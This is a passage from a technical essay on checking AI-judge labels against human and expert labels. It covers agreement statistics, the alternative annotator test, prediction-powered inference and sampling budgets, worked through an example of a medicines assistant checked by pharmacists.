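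The usual check sometimes works. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs that raters label for whether one sentence follows from the other, the same judge ranked first by an ordinary agreement statistic and by accuracy in estimating shares. On summary fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet by one statistic, and choosing it added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Newer models have since replaced these judges, so the rankings are of historical interest, but a newer judge can still decide doubtful cases differently from people.

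Guerdan and colleagues recommend fully specifying tasks where possible and using response sets otherwise. For response sets, they compare the share of people who would tick each option with the judge's share. They add up the squared differences for each answer, then average these sums across answers. If 80 percent of people would tick "acceptable" and 60 percent "unacceptable" for an answer, and the judge's figures are 70 and 50 percent, the sum for that answer is 0.02.

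A developer who already has a large set of forced choices can ask people for both kinds of rating on a small subset and use these paired ratings to estimate F. In the simulations, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as knowing F completely. But the simulations gave every item in a task the same β, so only one number had to be estimated from the 100 pairs. If people settle doubtful cases one way for blood thinners and another way for antibiotics, an estimate from 100 pairs will be much rougher.

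The problem extends to methods that combine human and AI labels. Guerdan and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference and the Bradley-Terry model both build on human ratings, so their results call both into question. If the human labels are forced choices on items the raters were unsure about, even an unbiased method such as PP-SSL will reproduce the choices they happened to make.

### What a majority vote discards

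A common way to get one label per item is to ask several people and keep the majority verdict. If five raters are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 94 percent of the time. But voting doesn't remove errors that most raters make. If each contract rater independently has a 30 percent chance of spotting the missing warning in the warfarin answer, a majority of five will spot it only about 16 percent of the time, which is less often than a single rater would.

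Voting also discards real disagreement when the question is one of preference. If 70 percent of users prefer the shorter of two answers on every question, large panels will vote for the shorter one nearly every time, and the final labels will look unanimous even though 30 percent of users disagreed.

This also affects training. With individual labels, the shorter answer's score settles 0.85 above the longer one's. With unanimous labels, no finite difference between the scores fits perfectly, so training keeps pushing them apart until something else stops it. Keeping the individual labels, or the share of raters behind each verdict, avoids this. But neither shows whether the other 30 percent wanted something different, made a mistake, or found both answers reasonable and happened to pick the longer one.

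### Whose judgment?

A sample of human labels can only represent some population, and the developer has to choose which. In Guerdan and colleagues' framework, the raters come from a defined group, such as the users in a region or a set of licensed radiologists. For the medicines model, the developer could choose the users, the contract raters or the pharmacists.

The choice of population can change the weights a great deal. Suppose the judge's gradient bias is 0.05 relative to users, 0.1 relative to contract raters and 0.2 relative to pharmacists, and the noise term S/n is 0.01 in each case. ABC-Align's formula then gives the human correction a weight of 0.2 with users' labels, 0.5 with contract raters' labels and 0.8 with pharmacists' labels. The judge is the same each time, and each weight is optimal for its own population. If a developer trains on contract labels and reports that the mixture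 follows "human judgment", that claim is supported only for the contract raters.

Users are best placed to judge whether an answer is clear or its tone is kind, but they are poor judges of whether it is true, because they usually ask about things they do not know. Contract raters are easier to hire, but they are rarely the people the developer most cares about, and their labels may reflect their instructions as much as their own opinions. Experts know the facts, but their tastes may differ from those of users. For example, a pharmacist might prefer a longer list of cautions than a patient would read.

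Judgments also vary within any population. Guerdan and colleagues note that whether a text is toxic can depend on its cultural context, so a sample that leaves out the people a comment targets may produce a clear verdict that those people would reject. Their own model makes the simplifying assumption that everyone who finds the same options reasonable picks among them in the same way, so it cannot describe two groups that choose differently among the same reasonable options.

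### Labels from careful experts

A practical developer may reply that qualified people with enough time, access to sources and written criteria will still produce labels that are good enough for many tasks, though not infallible.

This is right for many questions of fact. More time reduces careless errors, which are the errors in E. Reference works let a pharmacist look up an interaction instead of relying on memory. Written criteria can settle in advance what raters should do when more than one verdict seems reasonable, which removes the guesswork in F. Most pharmacists who follow the rule "reject any answer that recommends ibuprofen to someone on warfarin without mentioning bleeding" will label the warfarin answer correctly.

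Such labels can be useful even when some are wrong. If the pharmacists are wrong on 2 percent of answers, independently of the judge, a judge that is wrong on 5 percent will disagree with them on about 7 percent, and one that is wrong on 15 percent will disagree on about 16 percent. The better judge still disagrees with them less often, although even a perfect judge would disagree on the 2 percent that the pharmacists got wrong.

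The argument depends on that independence. If the pharmacists rely on an out-of-date reference work that the judge also learned from, they will share its mistakes, and spending more time with the same source will not help. Experts are also a weaker standard where the evidence is unsettled, for example on whether a patient should take a new drug whose long-term effects nobody has studied. Careful experts can disagree on such questions, and a single label would hide the disagreement.

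Criteria can also produce agreement without settling the underlying question. Suppose pharmacists disagree about whether an answer must mention rare side effects, and the developer writes a rule that it must. Their labels will now match because they all apply the same rule. This agreement shows that the rule is clear, but the developer still has to decide whether it is good for patients. Stricter criteria would change the labels, and therefore the judge's measured bias and the weights.

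For the medicines model, then, the developer would do better to split "acceptable" into separate questions. Pharmacists can use a reference work to judge whether the stated interactions are correct, and most items will have a single right answer. They can also judge whether the advice is cautious enough, but the developer should let them select more than one verdict. Users should judge whether the answer is clear, and the developer should keep the minority's judgments as well as the majority's. Each question then has its own standard and can have its own weights. Only the question about interactions has anything close to a gold standard, and a good score on it is no evidence about the other two.

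## What do agreement statistics show, and what do they miss?

After choosing a question and the people who should answer it, a developer usually measures how often the AI judge's answers match theirs. The simplest agreement statistic is percent agreement, the share of items with matching labels. In the medicines example, the judge and the contract raters agree on 80 percent of items.

### Correcting for chance

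Some of those matches would occur even if neither source had read the answers. The judge accepts 80 percent of answers and the raters accept 70 percent. Two independent sources with those habits would both accept 56 percent of the answers (0.8 × 0.7) and both reject 6 percent (0.2 × 0.3), so they would agree on 62 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how far the real agreement exceeds this, as a share of the most it could:

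κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa suits two sources that label the same items with unordered categories. But human labels often come from many people who each rate a few items, sometimes on a scale. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, for items that some raters skipped, and for ordered ratings:

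α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two labels of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. The developer chooses how much each mismatch counts. On a five-point scale, for example, squaring the distance between labels makes a mismatch between 1 and 5 count sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5. In the medicines example, where labels either match or do not, Dₒ is 0.2. Three quarters of the labels are acceptances, so Dₑ is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, and alpha is also about 0.47.

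Whether 0.47 is good depends on how well people agree with one another on the same task. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports alpha among people on 20 datasets. It ranged from 0.01 for judging which of two synthetic voices sounded more natural to 0.90 for judging how lonely a text's writer seemed. It was below 0.2 on most of the datasets in which people chose between generated outputs. For generated images it was 0.12, which means that two people agree about 56 percent of the time if they choose each option equally often. On preferences like these, which reward models learn from, a judge can agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still get a low score.

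### When errors are rare

Percent agreement is most misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose experts check 1,000 answers and find a false statement in 100 of them. A judge that never flags anything agrees with the experts on the other 900, or 90 percent, although it has found no errors. Chance agreement is also 90 percent, so kappa is 0.

A second judge flags 60 of the 100 false answers and 60 of the 900 sound ones. It disagrees with the experts on 100 answers, 40 false ones it missed and 60 sound ones it flagged, so its percent agreement is also 90, and its kappa is 0.49.

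Kappa also changes with how common false answers are, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of false answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones. If half the test answers are false, it agrees with the experts on 87.5 percent and has a kappa of 0.75. If only 2 percent are false, its agreement rises to 94.7 percent but its kappa falls to 0.36. A developer therefore cannot compare kappas from test sets with different shares of false answers. The share of false answers that the judge misses and the share of sound answers that it flags are more useful, because both are easy to interpret and neither depends directly on how common false answers are.

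### When the human labels are wrong

Suppose the human labels on 1,000 yes/no items are right 80 percent of the time. A judge that is right on every item will agree with 800 of the labels, or 80 percent. A judge that repeats 150 of the 200 labeling mistakes and makes no others is right on only 850 items, but it agrees with 950 of the labels, or 95 percent.

This reversal can happen only if a judge tends to make the same mistakes as people. If their mistakes are independent, the more accurate judge agrees with people more often, as long as people are right more than half the time.

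Agreement also has no direction. The 80 percent agreement between the AI judge and the contract raters fits all of these cases:

| Both right | Only raters right | Only judge right | Both wrong | Raters' accuracy | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 800 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| 800 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 500 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 60% | 60% |

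Agreement alone cannot show which source deserves more weight, because the labels could be identical in every row while only the truth differed. Percent agreement, kappa and alpha would then be the same in every row, and so would ABC-Align's weights, which depend only on the gradients that the labels produce. Yet the developer should trust the raters in the first row, the judge in the second, and neither in the last.

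### The alternative annotator test

When several people label each item, the developer can compare how often the judge agrees with them to how often they agree with one another. Two people who are each right 80 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, agree with each other on 68 percent of yes/no items. A perfect judge would agree with each of them on 80 percent. A judge that agrees with people more often than they agree with one another may therefore be at least as accurate as they are.

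Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a statistical test of whether the judge matches the other annotators at least as well as a left-out human does. The procedure has four steps:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items.
2. The developer leaves out one person and counts, for each item, how many of the others gave the same label as the judge and how many gave the same label as the left-out person. The higher count wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both.
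3. A t-test checks whether the judge's share of wins is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of AI labels.
4. The developer repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

A judge can pass the test even if people outdo it more often than it outdoes them. Suppose three pharmacists label 100 answers, and the judge wins 12 outright against the first pharmacist, loses 18 and ties on 70. Counting ties as wins for both, the judge wins 82 percent and the pharmacist 88 percent. With ε = 0.2 the judge beats this pharmacist, because the six-point gap is significantly less than 20 points (p ≈ 0.006), but with ε = 0.1 it does not (p ≈ 0.23).

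Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, mainly because expert labels cost more. This makes financial sense, but it tolerates the largest shortfall where expertise matters most. They accept other values if researchers can justify them, for example by the consequences of mistakes. The choice of ε can determine whether a model passes. Almost every model they examined passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05.

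They tested six models from 2024 and earlier on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. No model passed on MT-Bench, the dataset closest to preference labelling, in which experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape.

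The test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which rules out much crowdsourced data. Omar and colleagues remove this requirement. They draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the judge's label, and compare alpha before and after the replacement. They repeat this on many resampled versions of the data. The judge passes if alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement, 1 − α, in at least 95 percent of them. For example, if alpha among people is 0.6, it must stay above 0.56 after the replacement.

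With newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings. The number rose to 95 when each judge used its best prompt, but some of that rise may be luck, since a judge with up to five prompts has up to five chances to pass. The task mattered more than the judge. Every judge passed at reading star ratings from restaurant reviews, but none did at rating how persuasive an argument was.

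One image dataset also had reference labels that did not come from the raters. The average person was right on 94 percent of its images. Nine combinations of judge and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test can track accuracy, but it comes from a task that people find easy.

### What a pass leaves open

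Both versions use the annotators' shared judgment as the target. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a judge that always gives the majority verdict gets the highest possible score. But the majority can be wrong, as it would be about the warfarin answer. Suppose three contract raters all overlook the same kind of missing warning in 30 of 100 answers and label the other 70 correctly. A perfect judge ties with each rater on 70 answers and loses on 30, so it fails with ε = 0.1. A judge that copies the raters' mistakes ties on all 100 and passes.

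Partly shared mistakes are less of a problem. In simulations where people and the judge tended to make the same wrong choice, Omar and colleagues found that judges less accurate than people still passed the test less than 5 percent of the time. But they acknowledge that the test cannot detect errors the judge shares with the annotators.

The original test has another weakness when errors are rare. Suppose three pharmacists agree that exactly 10 of 100 answers contain a false statement. A judge that never flags anything ties with each pharmacist on 90 answers and loses on 10. It is ten points behind, which is significantly less than 20, so it passes with ε = 0.2. Something similar happened when experts rated whether summaries were consistent with their sources and gave the top score 89 percent of the time. Mistral 7B did far better than the other models on the test's measure for comparing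 judges, because it was the only one whose ratings were similarly lopsided. Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that gives more weight to items with rare labels, which would put the judge that never flags anything 50 points behind. Omar and colleagues' version catches this judge without a correction, because replacing one label in three with the judge's would cut alpha from 1 to about 0.46.

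A pass means less when the annotators are weak. Omar and colleagues found that a judge giving random labels could pass when alpha among human annotators was below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A pass against a large pool can also hide a failure within a smaller group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four judges passed against the whole pool of 123 annotators, but only one passed within all 13 demographic groups. The other three all narrowly failed among Latinx annotators.

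Even a sound pass shows only that the judge can replace one typical annotator. A developer who trains mainly on AI labels replaces nearly all of them, so any bias in the judge has a much larger effect. The test therefore does not determine how much weight to give AI labels in a mixture.

### Agreement with labels already in the mixture

Chance correction assumes that two sets of labels agree beyond chance only because both reflect something about the items. That assumption fails when a developer checks a mixture against human labels that helped to produce it. Suppose three raters label yes/no items by tossing coins, and a majority vote combines their labels. Any two raters agree half the time, but each agrees with the majority 75 percent of the time because each casts one of the three votes. Kappa between a rater and the majority is therefore 0.5, although the labels contain no information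 about the items. It would still be 0.5 for each human rater if an AI judge cast one of the votes.

Suppose instead that a developer uses the contract raters' labels for the 1,000 answers they saw and the AI judge's labels for the other 9,000. The combined labels will match the raters on all 1,000, so a check on those answers will show 100 percent agreement. If the judge would match the raters on 80 percent of the other 9,000, the true agreement across all 10,000 is 82 percent.

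The alternative annotator test avoids this by removing each person from the group before comparing that person with it. A developer could check a mixture the same way by dropping one rater's labels, recomputing the weights without them, and comparing the new mixture with the dropped labels. This removes the effect of that rater's own labels, but not the effect of mistakes that all the raters make. Human labels can also reach the mixture through the judge's training. Calderon and colleagues warn that public datasets such as MT-Bench may have been in the training data of the models they tested, which could raise agreement without making the judge better at new items.

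### High agreement with a wrong ranking

Developers often collect labels to find out which of two models is better. Guerdan and colleagues measure a judge's bias in such conclusions separately from its agreement with people, because agreement counts disagreements without regard to which way they lean. Suppose people compare models A and B on 1,000 questions and prefer A on 520. Two judges rate the same answers:

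| | Prefers B where people prefer A | Prefers A where people prefer B | Agreement | Kappa | Questions won by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 80 | 20 | 90% | 0.80 | 460 |
| Judge 2 | 156 | 144 | 70% | 0.40 | 508 |

Judge 1 agrees with people far more often than judge 2 but ranks the models the wrong way round. When it disagrees with people, it mostly favours B, perhaps because B's answers are longer, while judge 2's disagreements favour each model about equally often. When two models are close in quality, a judge with a high kappa can still rank them wrongly.

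This matters for testing an adaptive weighting because a model trained on a judge's labels learns to produce answers the judge prefers. If the same judge then compares that model with one trained on human labels, then where it disagrees with people, it will tend to favour the model trained on its own labels.

### What researchers should disclose

Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe the annotators, including their expertise, training and instructions, and to report how well they agreed with one another. They also ask researchers to justify their choice of ε and give the scores of every judge they compared. Omar and colleagues likewise want researchers to report human agreement beside every verdict.

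Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, go further, with 45 questions for anyone who uses a language model as a judge. The questions fall into five groups, or cards:

- **Context:** the domain and its risks, where the items came from, who will use the results, and the researchers' own background
- **Evaluation criteria:** what the judge is meant to measure, how the researchers chose and validated the criteria, what the criteria miss, and whose values they reflect
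- **Prototyping:** how the researchers built the test set, whether it includes hard cases, which models and prompts they tried, and when they stopped making changes
- **Pipeline:** the model's version, settings and date of access, the full prompt, the cost, and how the output becomes a score
- **Evaluation:** the metrics and baselines, results that are not only averages, the limitations, and the harm that wrong results could do

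Chehbouni and colleagues point out that correlation with a reference metric captures only one aspect of validity, and that researchers often assume a judge validated on one task will work on another. Omar and colleagues found that pass rates differed sharply between tasks, which supports the second point. The cards come from a literature review rather than from a trial of whether they improve evaluations.

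None of the 45 questions directly covers whether the labels used to check a judge also helped to train or weight it, so a developer who reports on an adaptive weighting should add this information. Publishing the full table of matches and mismatches for each kind of question would also help, since readers can calculate percent agreement, kappa and both error rates from the table but cannot recover it from a single statistic.

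## How much can a small expert-labelled sample establish?

The 200 pharmacist labels can serve as an outside check on a mixture of AI and contract labels. Because the pharmacists labelled a random sample of answers, the developer can also calculate how far a percentage measured on the sample is likely to be from the figure for all 10,000. That calculation accounts only for chance differences between the sample and the full set. If the pharmacists are wrong about something, having them label more answers will not correct it.

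### What 200 labels can measure

Suppose the developer trains a reward model on a weighted mixture of AI and contract labels, leaving out the 200 answers that the pharmacists saw. The developer then picks a cut-off score, so that the reward model labels every answer acceptable or unacceptable. It matches the pharmacists on 180 of their 200 answers, or 90 percent. For a share p measured on n randomly chosen items, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

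1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here the margin is about 4 points, so agreement across all 10,000 answers is probably between 86 and 94 percent. Halving the margin would take four times as many labels.

The overall agreement figure can hide low agreement on hard answers. Suppose agreement is 95 percent on the easy 80 percent of answers and 70 percent on the hard 20 percent. The sample contains only 40 hard answers, so the margin on them is about 14 points, and the true agreement could be between 56 and 84 percent. The weights also matter most for hard answers, because they mainly affect answers on which the judge and the contract raters differ, and those tend to be hard. To reduce the margin on hard answers to 4 points, the developer would need about 500 of them, which would require a random sample of about 2,500 answers.

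Rare errors are even harder to measure. If one answer in 500 leaves out a dangerous interaction, a random sample of 200 has a 67 percent chance of containing none of them. If the pharmacists find none in 200, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below 1.5 percent, which allows almost 150 such answers in the full set.

### Comparing two weightings

Often the developer only needs to know which of two weightings is better. Checking both on the same 200 answers helps, because only the answers that get different labels under the two weightings can affect the comparison.

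Suppose the two reward models differ on 16 of the 200. There are only two possible labels, so exactly one model matches the pharmacist on each of the 16. If neither model were better, each of the 16 would be like a coin toss. A split of 13–3 or wider, in either direction, would happen 2.1 percent of the time, and a split of 12–4 or wider 7.7 percent. By the usual 5 percent standard, 13–3 is significant and 12–4 is not, so one mistake by a pharmacist could change the result.

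A 13–3 split is a difference of 5 percentage points in agreement. If the developer had checked each reward model on a separate sample of 200, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 6 points, so the same gap would not have been significant.

A result like 12–4 does not show that the two weightings are equally good. Even if one is right on three quarters of all answers where the two differ, it has only about a 40 percent chance of being right on at least 13 in a sample of 16.

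The developer can make this comparison with fewer labels by asking the pharmacists to label only answers on which the two reward models differ. Running both models on all 10,000 answers takes none of the pharmacists' time. If the models differ on 8 percent, as in the sample, that is 800 answers, and the pharmacists can label 100 of them drawn at random. All 100 labels then help compare the models, whereas a random sample of 100 from the full set would contain about eight useful ones. A 61–39 split would be significant. But the developer can't use these labels to estimate how accurate either model is overall, because they leave out the 9,200 answers on which the two agree and may both be wrong.

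### Sampling by stratum

A developer who cares about the hard answers can decide in advance how many labels to spend on them. Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and each group is a stratum. With the same agreement rates as before, the approximate margins for 200 labels are:

| Easy answers labelled | Hard answers labelled | Margin, easy | Margin, hard | Margin, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
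| 160 | 40 | 3.4 | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| 130 | 70 | 3.7 | 10.7 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 150 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 5.1 |

Changing the sample from 160 easy and 40 hard answers to an even split reduces the margin of error on hard answers by more than a third and leaves the overall margin unchanged. The developer must then weight the two groups by their true sizes, because a plain average over the even split would give 82.5 percent agreement instead of 90.

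The developer also has to sort the answers into groups before the pharmacists label them, using something known about all 10,000, such as the type of drug or the judge's confidence. If the developer sorts by confidence, the easy group will include the judge's confident mistakes, so it still needs a fair number of labels.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that evaluations can become biased or unstable when a judge is more reliable on some items than on others. Its method builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate, and a stratified version lets those rates differ between groups. But using more groups leaves fewer labels for each. If the developer split 200 labels evenly among ten types of drug, a 90 percent agreement rate for any one type would have a margin of error of 13 points.

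If nobody knows beforehand which groups are hard, the developer can shift the budget as labels come in. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) tests a policy that learns during collection where another human label would help most. The policy matched the accuracy of an even allocation with up to 22.7 percent fewer human labels on synthetic data, but at most 4.5 percent fewer on a real survey with 68 tasks. On a budget of 200 labels, that saves at most nine, so a sensible fixed split may be nearly as good.

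### Adding the AI judge's verdicts

The developer can get more out of 200 expert labels by combining them with the judge's verdicts on every answer. This is the original use of prediction-powered inference, which PP-SSL and ABC-Align adapt to training. Suppose a new version of the medicines model has written 10,000 answers and the AI judge accepts 85 percent of them. The pharmacists label a random 200. On those 200, the judge accepts 84 percent and the pharmacists accept 78 percent. The corrected acceptance rate is

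85 + (78 − 84) = 79 percent

The same correction works for a measured hallucination rate.

The main benefit is a smaller margin. Suppose the judge and the pharmacists disagree on 20 of the 200 answers. The judge accepts 16 that the pharmacists reject and rejects four that they accept, which makes up the net difference of 12 answers, or six points. The variance of the corrected rate has two parts:

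(variance of the judge's verdicts)/N + (variance of the difference between expert and judge)/n

With N = 10,000 and n = 200, the variance is 0.1275/10,000 + 0.0964/200, or about 0.0005, which gives a margin of 4.4 points. The pharmacists' 200 labels alone would give a margin of 5.7 points, and they would need to label about 347 answers to match the corrected figure. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that such intervals are valid without any assumption about the model that makes the predictions, so a bad judge only makes the interval wider.

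It can make the interval wider than the experts' labels would alone. If the judge and the pharmacists disagreed on 36 answers instead of 20, with the same net difference of 12, the margin would be 5.9 points, and with 60 disagreements it would be 7.6. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by applying only a share λ of the adjustment:

78 + λ(85 − 84)

Setting λ to 0 uses only the pharmacists' labels, and setting it to 1 gives the full correction. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the experts':

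λ* = (covariance of expert and judge labels) / ((1 + n/N) × variance of the judge's labels)

With 20 disagreements, λ* is about 0.76, the estimate is 78.8 percent, and the margin falls slightly, to 4.2 points.

The same formulas can be used to calculate how many expert labels a study needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) does this for a fixed number of AI labels. For a margin of 3 points, this developer would need about 730 pharmacist labels without the judge, or about 400 with it. According to the paper, treating predictions as if they were expert labels makes a study seem more powerful than it is. A developer who did that here would report 85 percent with a margin of 0.7 points, although the corrected estimate is six points lower.

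### How much the judge can save

In this example, the judge nearly doubled the value of the pharmacists' labels, and it could not have done much better. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when both sources give yes/no scores, the judge can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. Here ρ is about 0.69, so the ceiling is 1.9, however many answers the judge labels. No unbiased method that works from the scores alone can do better than prediction-powered inference with the best λ.

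They also prove that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. The judge can then save at most half of the expert labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are unacceptable and the judge makes 50 mistakes. If all 50 are false alarms, the judge catches every unacceptable answer, but only half of the answers it flags are unacceptable. Adding its verdicts would then give at most the precision of 1.9 times as many expert labels. The gain would be smaller if the judge missed some unacceptable answers and still made 50 mistakes in total.

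The limit is strictest for strong models. The judge currently agrees with the pharmacists on 90 percent of answers and the medicines model gets 78 percent right, so the twofold limit does not strictly apply. Dorner and colleagues' more general bound is 2/ε for a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model. Here the judge makes 20 mistakes and the model makes 44, so the bound is 4.4, although the actual ceiling is only 1.9. The twofold limit would apply if training raised the model's success rate to 92 percent while the judge's agreement stayed at 90 percent.

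Dorner and colleagues checked their result on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. With yes/no scores, the gain stayed below twofold except when the best models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give its confidence as a probability increased the gain, which slightly exceeded twofold with one other weaker model. Stratified sampling rarely beat the twofold limit for strong models. These models are now old, but the proof is not specific to them. It does assume that checking an answer is about as hard as producing one, so the gain might be far larger for a judge with a reliable drug database.

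The proof covers only unbiased estimates. A biased method such as ABC-Align can have a smaller error with few expert labels, but the developer would have to know that the bias is small, and measuring that bias is one of the main reasons to have an expert sample.

### When correction makes things worse

If the developer knew the best λ, using it could never do worse than using the expert labels alone, but in practice the developer has to estimate it from those same scarce labels. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask when a sample too small to estimate an average reliably can still reliably estimate the judge's quality.

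Their simplest result assumes normally distributed scores and a practically unlimited number of AI labels. Under these assumptions, using all n expert labels to estimate both λ and the acceptance rate improves on the expert labels alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2). Cross-fitting is a safer procedure that estimates λ on one half of the labels and the acceptance rate on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. It needs a correlation above 1/√(n/2 − 2).

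| Expert labels | Correlation needed, same labels for both | Correlation needed, cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

With 200 labels and a correlation of 0.69, the medicines developer can safely use the judge. But a developer who estimates a separate acceptance rate for each class of drug, with ten labels per class, could easily get worse results by using it. The possible harm is also greater with fewer labels. If the judge's labels were pure noise, cross-fitting would raise the variance by about 1 percent with 200 labels and by 25 percent with ten.

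Yes/no labels may need a larger sample than the table suggests. On protein-structure data with a correlation of 0.81, cross-fitting did better than the expert labels alone only with 20 or more labels, although eight should have been enough under the rule for normal scores. Mani and colleagues give an exact formula for other distributions. They suggest that researchers state a plausible range for the judge's quality, then calculate which method would do best. In their illustration, tuned correction was best across the whole range with 50 labels, but no method was with 20. This approach requires some outside knowledge of the judge, and a developer who estimates the judge's quality from the same few labels faces the small-sample problem again.

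### Separate samples for tuning and checking

Reusing labels also distorts the margin of error. Mani and colleagues show that when the developer picks λ and estimates the margin from the same labels, the usual formula gives a narrower margin than the expert labels alone, even if the judge is useless, so a narrower margin is not evidence that the judge helped. In the protein data, with 20 labels, the resulting intervals contained the true value only 87 percent of the time, less often than the intervals from cross-fitting or from expert labels alone. The estimates were often closer to the truth than those from cross-fitting, so the main problem is that the intervals are too narrow.

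For the medicines example, their formula also gives a bias of about 0.3 points with 200 labels, which is too small to matter, but more than 5 points with ten. The 4.2-point margin for the tuned estimate also comes from a single set of labels, so it is slightly too narrow.

Checking an adaptive weighting carries the same danger, because the developer may try many versions. Suppose ten weightings each have a true agreement rate of 90 percent with pharmacists, and their errors are independent. On a sample of 200, the best of the ten will score about 93 percent on average. Real weightings share many errors, which reduces the effect, but the best score is still likely to be too high.

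Setting aside 100 pharmacist labels for a final check avoids this, but it widens the margin of error on 90 percent agreement from 4 points to 6. Rotation wastes fewer labels. The developer splits the 200 labels into five groups of 40, sets the weights using four groups, checks them on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has served as the check. Zrnic and Candès use rotation in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) when the expert labels must also train the predicting model. They found that it was consistently more powerful than splitting off part of the labels for training and gave more stable intervals.

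But rotation checks the procedure for setting weights, not the final weights the developer will use, which differ slightly from those produced in each round. It also requires fitting everything five times, which takes little compute for a handful of weights but a lot for a language model.

Even careful splitting can leave a bias when all the parts come from one small sample. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the size of this bias in estimates of how a model performs in separate groups. Suppose the developer wants to score two estimates of agreement on the hard answers. The average of the 40 pharmacist labels has an expected squared error of 0.00525. The other estimate uses only AI labels and is five percentage points off, so its squared error is 0.0025 and it is the better estimate. By the paper's formula, scoring both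 against the same 40 labels understates the error of the pharmacists' average by its sampling variance, 0.00525, and overstates the error of the AI estimate by the same amount. Their scores average 0 and 0.00775, which reverses the true order. The paper offers a correction, but it relies on an approximation that improves as the sample grows.

The medicines developer would benefit from writing down which weighting will get the final check before anyone looks at the results, and from keeping a few labels unused until the end. Fifty such labels would give a margin of error of about 8 points on 90 percent agreement, which is enough to catch a serious failure but not to separate two good weightings.

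### Renewing the sample as the model changes

An expert-labelled sample covers answers from one version of the model. The pharmacists' labels on those answers stay correct, but training changes what the model writes. Dorner and colleagues note that a judge's bias can vary widely between models, so evaluators have to estimate it separately for each one. They also have to re-estimate bias during training because, in Frankel and colleagues' analysis, the judge's gradient bias depends on the model's current parameters and can change at every step.

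The change is unlikely to be random. Training on the judge's labels rewards every answer the judge accepts, including those it wrongly accepts, so the share of such answers may grow. Suppose that after more training the judge accepts 93 percent of the medicines model's answers and pharmacists would accept 81 percent, a gap of 12 points. A developer who still subtracts the old six points will report 87 percent, an apparent gain of eight points since the last check, when the real gain was two.

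A new sample of 200 would correct the estimate, but it might not be enough to show that the judge had changed. If the pharmacists now disagreed with the judge on 32 answers, the change in the judge's bias between the two samples would have a margin of about 7 points, larger than the change itself. The judge would also be less useful, because with the full correction the margin on the acceptance rate would be 5.3 points, barely smaller than the 5.4 from the pharmacists alone.

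With a fixed number of labels, collecting new ones during training therefore makes each estimate less precise. Splitting 200 labels across four stages of training leaves 50 for each, and the pharmacists' labels alone would then give a margin of error of about 11 points at every stage. A developer could instead use a few labels along the way to catch large changes and save most of them for the finished model. Reweighting old labels with density ratios, as in Debiased DPO, lets a developer keep using them, but only while the new answers still resemble the old ones.

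### Dividing a budget between kinds of label

Some of the money could also go to cheaper human judgments. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) consider a setting where two AI models each predict an item's label at no cost. A person can then either supply the true label or, for less money, say which prediction is closer to it. Their method, PCAL, uses a fully labelled pilot sample to estimate how much each kind of human judgment would reduce the variance of the final result. It then selects the mix that reduces the variance most within the budget.

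Comparisons provably cannot replace true labels completely. If a true label contains information that the guesses and the comparison lack, the variance grows without limit as the share of true labels approaches zero.

Comparisons are worth buying when

cost of a true label / cost of a comparison > (e₁ − e₃)/(e₂ − e₃)

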